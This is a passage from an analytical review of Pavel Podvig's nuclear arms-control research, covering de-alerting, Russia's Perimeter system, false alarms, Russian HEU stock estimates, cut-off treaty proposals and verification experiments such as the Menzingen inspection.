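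He also left out safer ways to arrange 500 warheads, such as putting one on each silo missile or sending more to sea, because the Russian military had already rejected most of the steps these would require. His result is a forecast of what Russia would do with 500 warheads, so the proposal could still work for a military willing to reorganise its forces.

### De-alerting in secret

De-alerting means changing weapons or procedures so that nobody can launch the missiles immediately, for example by removing their warheads. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, argued for it in a 1995 book and again in 1997 with Feiveson and von Hippel of Princeton. Supporters generally wanted each side to be able to verify the other's changes. They make a strong argument that if both sides can see that the missiles are off alert, neither can secretly prepare a disarming attack, and both have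 less need to react in minutes.

Podvig warned that this openness could lead each side, in a crisis, to rush to put its missiles back on alert before the other did. He also pointed out that inspection does nothing to prevent an accident, because a missile that can't be launched immediately is protected from immediate accidental launch whether or not anyone verifies its status. He proposed that both countries secretly keep their entire forces off alert most of the time, and regularly bring them back to alert so that nobody could be sure of their status. Either country could start alone, with no treaty or announcement. Bombers were already off alert, and he thought submarines on patrol could count as de-alerted too, so the main change would be to land-based missiles.

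An enemy could attack while the missiles were off alert, but Podvig replied that it would never know when that was and would have to assume that they were ready. If spies or satellites revealed when they were off alert, the missiles would be easier to destroy than before. Podvig did not say how to disable a silo missile covertly, and conceded that working this out might require knowledge of command systems that isn't public. His plan also loses much of the benefit of Blair's, because each side would still have to plan against an enemy on full alert, and the old reasons for launch on warning would remain.

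Dvorkin (2015) proposed a simpler approach in *Stabilizing Decisions*, calling on the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning together and stop practising it in exercises. Podvig had considered such political commitments in 2006 and found them useful but too easy to reverse, since the equipment would still be in place when an alarm came. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) raised a newer problem, that cyberwarfare had increased the potential for false alerts.

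### Perimeter

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Sutyagin and Podvig, 2001), a chapter in Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, covers what would happen after an alarm. Podvig's 2006 paper credits the chapter to him and Igor Sutyagin. They had few open sources, mainly Blair's 1995 book and the writings of Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on command systems. If Blair or Yarynich was wrong on a point, the chapter may well be wrong too.

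According to the two authors, the supreme commander, now the president, must issue a preliminary command before anyone can send a launch order. The system also requires a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning network. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have to order staff to generate that signal by hand. This makes it harder for one leader to start a war alone.

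An attack on Moscow might leave nobody to give the order. A central or reserve command centre can therefore launch with its own codes if three conditions hold:

1. Its equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The supreme commander has given permission in advance, probably together with the preliminary command.

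Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, is a backup system for sending the launch order if bombs have cut the normal communication lines. It launches command rockets, which broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

That last step is automatic, but it only relays an order that a person has already given. Soviet designers also planned a version in which the decision to launch would be automatic. Leaders would have switched Perimeter on at the first signs of an attack, and if nobody stopped it within a set time, the command rockets would have launched. Leaders who doubted a warning could then have waited, knowing that retaliation would follow if they died. The danger was that nobody might be able to stop it. By all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed this version.

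In his February 2025 working paper, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig came to the same conclusion with help from Soviet documents. One idea in the 1980s was to switch on the automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy, to discourage an attack on the leadership, but it did not get enough support. Podvig was less sure about the officers in the reserve command post, because nobody outside knows how much freedom they would have. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* quotes an Interfax headline that Perimeter "has been modernized", but this is not evidence that anyone has automated the decision.

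The working paper also departs sharply from Podvig's earlier view of Soviet strategy. In 1994 he had written that neither country could technically ride out an attack and then retaliate. He now argued that the Soviet Union had chosen this strategy around 1970, after considering and rejecting launch on warning. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet ones, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch during an attack, but still only after the first nuclear explosions. His newer evidence included a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov on the history of the Soviet forces and a book that Yarynich published in 2003. This evidence is better than what he had in 1994, though he still relies on Yarynich for much of the detail.

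### False alarms

This history led Podvig to play down the two most famous Russian false alarms. On 26 September 1983, the satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig thinks the alarm had already gone automatically up the chain to the General Staff before Petrov reported that it was false. The system had been in service for only nine months, and investigators reportedly blamed software that mishandled difficult lighting.

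Podvig believes that the military would probably have recognised the error without Petrov, and that at worst the leaders would have issued the preliminary command. That would have been more serious than it sounds, because the command also gives the reserve command post advance permission to launch, but the other two conditions for a launch would still have been missing.

In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch. Podvig doubts that he did. No disinterested source has confirmed the story, and Blair told Podvig of evidence that the day after the launch officials had shown Yeltsin how the terminal worked. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

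Podvig also collected less famous cases. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran a training program without telling his superiors. The program sent a false warning of a missile attack from China to every command centre up to the General Staff, and the early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 command centres of the Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. These cases support his view that distrust of the equipment made the Soviet Union safer, but they are few, and most happened when officers had little reason to expect an attack.

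American officers were quicker to act in June 1980, as Podvig recounted in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). A faulty 47-cent chip made a display at Strategic Air Command show two incoming missiles and then 200. The satellites and radars showed no attack, yet within about two minutes bomber crews had orders to start their engines. It took 32 minutes to close the last emergency conference. Three days later the fault came back, and the crews started their engines again. Podvig concluded that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He thought the same applied to artificial intelligence, and that the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it mattered more than whether AI processed some of the data. He added that he hadn't reviewed the literature on AI.

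### Russian early warning in 2026

Russia's stated policy has since moved closer to launch on warning. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for it or its allies, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the change may be meant to keep enemies uncertain, since the factors that put the Soviet Union off launch on warning remain. He says false alarms will be more dangerous if Russia has actually changed its procedures.

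The equipment has improved too. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning*, Russia has launched six satellites of a new type since November 2015, and four may have been working in January 2026. Four should be able to cover all likely launch areas, including those at sea, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Russia also has 11 new Voronezh radars at eight sites. In 2002 Podvig thought Russia would probably never rebuild the system, and he was wrong at least about the radars. The work has taken well over a decade, which by his reasoning is safer than a sudden repair, because officers have had time to learn the equipment's faults. But they may believe an alarm more readily as the equipment improves, and in 2006 he counted their doubts as a safeguard.

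## Fissile materials, verification and nuclear threats

Since 2010, Podvig has worked mostly on the warheads a country can keep after scrapping its missiles and the uranium and plutonium it can keep after dismantling its warheads. He has estimated how much of this material exists, proposed ways to stop states from making more, and tested how a state could prove that it has removed its weapons from a base.

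### Russia's highly enriched uranium

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and about 90 per cent of weapons-grade uranium. Russia does not publish how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) it has. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia’s nuclear complex* (2009) put the 2008 stock at about 950 tons, give or take at least 30 per cent. In *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011), Podvig sought a better figure by calculating how much enrichment the Soviet plants could have done and subtracting what had gone to other uses.

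Podvig estimated how the capacity of the Soviet Union's four enrichment plants changed over the years, using scattered facts about when buildings opened, what machines they held and how much each upgrade raised output. He estimated that the first plant, which opened in the Urals in 1949, had a capacity of about 0.01 million separative work units (SWU, a measure of enrichment effort) a year. He estimated that its capacity had reached 0.9 million SWU a year by the end of 1957, which fits a description of its output as 100 times that of 1950.

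The four plants together had produced about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987. Fuel for power reactors, including exports, took 107 million, naval fuel 28.5 million and research reactor fuel 0.5 million. That left 264 million for weapons-grade uranium.

Turning this into tons requires one more number, the share of uranium-235 that the plants left behind in their waste, or "tails". The standard formula for the work needed to make one kilogram of product is

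V(p) + (F − 1) × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)) and F = (p − t) / (f − t)

Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the feed, and F is the feed in kilograms. Podvig used 90 per cent for p, 0.265 per cent for t and 0.667 per cent for f, so each kilogram of product takes 223 kilograms of feed and about 211 SWU. At that rate, 264 million SWU is enough for about 1,250 tons.

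He thought uncertainty in the separative work could change the result by 110 tons, and uncertainty in the tails by 40 tons. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(110² + 40²), or about 120 tons. The allowance for tails looks a little small, because he accepted that the true average could be as high as 0.3 per cent, and the formula then gives about 1,320 tons. That is still within his overall range.

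| | Tons of HEU |
|---|---|
| Produced for weapons and related uses by 1988 | 1,250 |
| Diluted and sold to the United States as reactor fuel | −400 |
| Used in plutonium and tritium production reactors | −45 |
| Diluted under a smaller American programme | −12.6 |
| Used in research reactors | −12.3 |
| Lost to waste | −10 |
| Used in nuclear tests | −7 |
| Mixed into Soviet power reactor fuel | −1.8 |
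| Left in September 2010 | about 760 |

Some of the smaller entries are guesses. For the tests, Podvig assumed 15 kilograms of HEU in a device of 20 to 150 kilotons and 25 kilograms in one of up to 1.5 megatons. Even if these amounts were off by half, the total would change by less than four tons.

He expected the stock to fall to about 655 tons by the end of 2013, when the sales to the United States were due to end. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) later gave a range of 617 to 680 tons. The journal's *Editors' Note* (2011) said that independent analysts could make "consistent and increasingly detailed estimates" from public information. Agreement among these estimates does not confirm them, though, because outside analysts draw on much the same public record. Podvig does the same kind of accounting for the whole world in his chapters for the Stockholm yearbook,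 including the 2025 chapter, which he wrote with Friederike Frieß, Moritz Kütt and Zia Mian.

### A simple cut-off treaty

At 20 kilograms each, 655 tons would be enough for more than 30,000 warheads. A stockpile this large is the main difficulty with a fissile material cut-off treaty (FMCT), which would ban the production of HEU and plutonium for weapons, because Russia could sign one and lose nothing. Patton and Podvig (2025) point out in *Verification Without a Treaty* that France, Russia, Britain and the United States have all declared that they no longer produce such material.

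Diplomats have discussed the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that works by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*. Any one of them can therefore block talks. Podvig circulated a narrower version as a UNIDIR discussion paper in November 2024 and presented it at a conference in August 2025. In *A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, Podvig (2025) proposes banning only weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, which would exempt most civilian material and most naval fuel. According to his history of Soviet production, most Russian submarines ran on uranium enriched to between 20 and 45 per cent.

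The exemptions would make the treaty easier to check, since inspectors could concentrate on whether a plant was making weapons-grade material. But if the treaty drew the line at 90 per cent, a state could legally stockpile uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which by the formula above takes about 98 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

In *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, Podvig (2024) asked whether a treaty should also require states to eliminate the material they already have. His simple version of the treaty concentrates on new production, but would set up institutions and technical arrangements that states could use to eliminate old stocks. That is unlikely to satisfy Pakistan, which has long blocked negotiations because a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stock. Pakistan's objection is strong. The proposal, which Podvig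 designed around the positions of "some key nuclear states", suits states with large stocks much better than those with small ones.

### Locking up the short-range weapons

Podvig has also looked for ways to control non-strategic nuclear weapons, which include short-range missiles, torpedoes and bombs for tactical aircraft. Russia and the United States have limited their long-range weapons for decades, but no treaty limits the number of non-strategic ones. In 2017 the United States had an estimated 180 of them in Europe, and Russia had an estimated 2,000. Most proposals for controlling them required the two governments to exchange data that neither wanted to give.

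In the UNIDIR paper *Lock them Up*, Podvig and Serrat (2017) proposed a way to avoid counting the warheads. Both countries would move all their non-strategic warheads to a few central stores, far from the aircraft and missiles that could deliver them. Inspectors would then visit the emptied bases without needing to see a weapon, so neither side would have to reveal the design or number of its warheads. New START had set a precedent by counting the warheads mounted on missiles but not those in reserve.

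Russia already says it keeps these weapons at "centralized storage bases", but Podvig (2023) explained in *Menzingen Verification Experiment* that this phrase could cover both 12 large national stores and about 35 smaller ones that serve particular bases. The United States keeps its bombs in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters. At the highest level of alert, crews load the bombs and the aircraft can take off in less than 15 minutes. The proposal would empty both the vaults and the smaller Russian stores.

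NATO wanted something closer to equal numbers, and the American Senate had asked for an agreement that addressed the disparity. Under this plan Russia would keep all its warheads on its own territory and could truck them back to the bases in a crisis. Podvig answers that moving them would be a deliberate and highly visible step. Russia's own conditions were that all the American bombs leave Europe and that missile defence and space weapons be on the agenda.

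Podvig and Serrat suggested that states start with political declarations, then invite each other to disused storage sites to practise inspections, and negotiate a treaty only when relations improved.

### The inspection at Menzingen

UNIDIR held a practice inspection on 8 March 2023, on neutral ground. The Swiss army lent it a former air defence station near Menzingen, in the canton of Zug. The site measures about 600 by 400 metres, similar in size to the secured area of a real weapons store. It has 16 launch pads and 32 hardened bunkers. Six people played the inspectors, six the hosts and six the observers. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory and Open Nuclear Network, which analyses satellite images, also took part.

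Podvig and his colleagues adapted the rules from New START and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. On 6 March the inspectors emailed that they would arrive in Lucerne the next day, but they didn't name the site they wanted to see until eight in the morning on 8 March. Under the rules, the hosts then had an hour to lock the site down so that nothing large enough to hold a weapon could leave. Satellite images were meant to be used to check this while the inspectors were on the road, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*.

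Podvig accepted that a cheating host would start removing its weapons at the first notice, well before any lockdown. But he argued that emptying a real store would take several vehicles or aircraft, and that the host could never rule out satellite observation.

The inspectors split into two teams and walked the site with a map on which the hosts had marked each building as either a possible weapons store or "auxiliary". Some buildings were easy to check, including a radio building with stairs and a door too narrow for a weapon, and a small, suspicious-looking structure that was a toilet. The hosts had marked the garages as auxiliary, but after a harder check the inspectors decided they could hold weapons and said so in their report.

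Then one team found a bunker missing from the map. The hosts said it was part of the launch control system and refused to open it. The inspectors measured the door, photographed it with an instant camera and concluded that the bunker was identical to those marked as possible stores. They also challenged the label on an underground structure elsewhere on the site. Under a real agreement, both disputes would have gone to a joint commission.

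The day's most useful result was the host's refusal to open the locked bunker. A cheating host would hide a weapon there, and the inspectors could not tell whether the refusal was innocent. Podvig argues that inspections rarely catch a violation directly, and that a host's unwillingness to cooperate is the most reliable sign of one. His view fits the record of earlier treaties, but it relies heavily on political judgement.

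For the indoor inspection, the team chose two of the bunkers marked as possible stores. The rules sorted any objects inside by how inspectors could check them:

- **Category A:** things that inspectors could check by eye, such as an open container or a marked training weapon.
- **Category B:** small closed containers, which they could check by measuring neutrons.
- **Category C:** containers that might have shielding inside, which called for a method using an active radiation source.
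- **Category D:** objects resembling the American storage vaults.

The neutron test came from New START. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so inspectors measure the neutrons near the object and compare the average with a threshold based on the natural background. The treaty text quoted in *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) counts the object as non-nuclear if the average is no higher than the threshold. The test works only if the other side's weapons contain plutonium and nothing blocks the neutrons. New START forbade containers during the measurement, but a storage bunker may be full of them, so the organisers added a method developed at Princeton for Category C.

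Four other bunkers held containers for the radiation measurements. Spiez Laboratory had put gamma and neutron sources in some of them to test how inspectors would respond to a suspicious reading.

Podvig concluded that the exercise demonstrated the "viability" of the approach. That seems right for the procedures, since a small team managed to inspect a realistic site and its disagreements with the hosts produced a usable written record. The exercise provides much less evidence about whether inspectors would catch cheating. The script fixed in advance which two bunkers the inspectors would choose, they confirmed the site's location on the hosts' smartphones, and nobody checked whether the radiation equipment had been tampered with.

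### Proof without inspectors

Two weeks before the exercise, Russia had suspended New START. Russia and the United States both promised to keep to its limits, but neither would let the other check. In their 2025 UNIDIR report, Podvig and Tamara Patton, a researcher at Princeton, asked what a state could prove by itself. In what they call "demonstrative verification", a state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for checking it, and carries out the procedure in a way outsiders can follow, mainly with commercial satellite images.

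Their main example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100:

1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty ones and publishes a "hash" of each entry. This is a string of characters that hides the entry but would no longer match if the state changed it later.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. It could be the EuroMillions lottery, or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake readings. The state reveals both entries, and a further random choice picks one of the two silos.
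4. The state shows that this silo is empty.

The last step is hard because a satellite may not be able to see to the bottom of a silo. Patton and Podvig suggest leaving the cover open for a long time, since no one would expose a nuclear missile to the weather. Alternatively, the state could livestream the silo's opening and paint beside it a pattern that satellites could find later.

The weak point is the secret list, because the state could hide missiles by listing some empty silos twice. Suppose the state really has 150 missiles, which leaves only 150 empty silos to fill 200 entries. If it lists 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of picking one, and five demonstrations have a 76 per cent chance of picking at least one. It could avoid this risk by listing 50 of the empty silos twice instead. Patton and Podvig have the state reveal two entries to guard against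 this, but concede that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. Here it is about one in 400 (50 matching pairs out of 19,900). For an even chance of finding a duplicate in one draw, the state would have to reveal about two dozen entries, which would give away far more about its silos.

The timing also needs work. They propose picking the silo a day ahead, so that the state has no time to remove a missile. But they estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so the state could easily do both within a day. Picking the silo later, or close satellite coverage in between, would fix this.

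In their second example, Patton and Podvig suggest that a state could put heavy barriers in front of the warhead bunkers at its storage sites, fitted with metal reflectors that show up clearly on satellite radar. If the barriers did not move, observers would know that nobody had taken weapons out that way. A state might do this in a crisis to show that it is not preparing to use nuclear weapons. They propose field tests first, because it is not clear that radar satellites can detect a barrier that someone has moved and carefully put back.

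The idea fits poorly with Podvig's 2006 argument for taking missiles off alert in secret. He feared that doing so openly could start a race to put them back on alert. A state that moved its barriers during a crisis, even for maintenance, could cause the same alarm. The report allows for public notice of maintenance, but a worried opponent might not believe it.

### Nuclear danger since 2022

Podvig's UNIDIR reports carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' own. He writes more freely in the press, and his website lists 87 op-eds and columns going back to 1995.

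In October 2022, Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, and President Biden had just said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Podvig wrote in *The Moscow Times* that a Russian nuclear strike was not a threat, "at least not yet", and argued that Russia was still several steps away from using a nuclear weapon.

Podvig's research on storage supports the practical part of his argument. Before Russia could use a non-strategic weapon, special troops would have to take it out of storage, drive it to a meeting point and hand it over for loading, and other governments would have a good chance of noticing. But Russia can also carry out some of these steps as an exercise, as it did in 2024, which makes them a less reliable warning. The fact that Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in 2022 doesn't settle the argument either, because the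 risk Biden described could still have been serious.

In November 2023 Podvig argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the magazine should move its Doomsday Clock away from midnight. The clock symbolizes how close humanity is to destroying itself, and that January the *Bulletin* had set it to 90 seconds, the closest ever, largely because of the war in Ukraine. Podvig had served from 2008 to 2010 on the magazine's Science and Security Board, which sets the clock. The board was not persuaded by his argument, and it left the clock at 90 seconds in January 2024 and moved it a second closer a year later. Its strongest argument was that the war could still escalate by accident or miscalculation, a danger Podvig also takes seriously in his work on false alarms. The board also considers climate change, disease and new technologies, so its decision was only partly a response to him.

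New START expired in February 2026. Podvig spoke at American University that January, at Princeton in February and at a State Department briefing in March about what might follow the treaty. His most developed published answer is in his report with Patton, which describes a new binding treaty between Russia and the United States as "extremely difficult" and proposes demonstrations that states can carry out in the meantime.

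The best argument against relying on them is that a state designing its own test also decides what everyone else sees. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States said violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials did not attend, and the United States left the treaty that August. Patton and Podvig reply that a state should publish its procedure in advance and let outsiders gather the evidence themselves. That would have made the Russian display more convincing, but the United States would still have had to be willing to examine the evidence.
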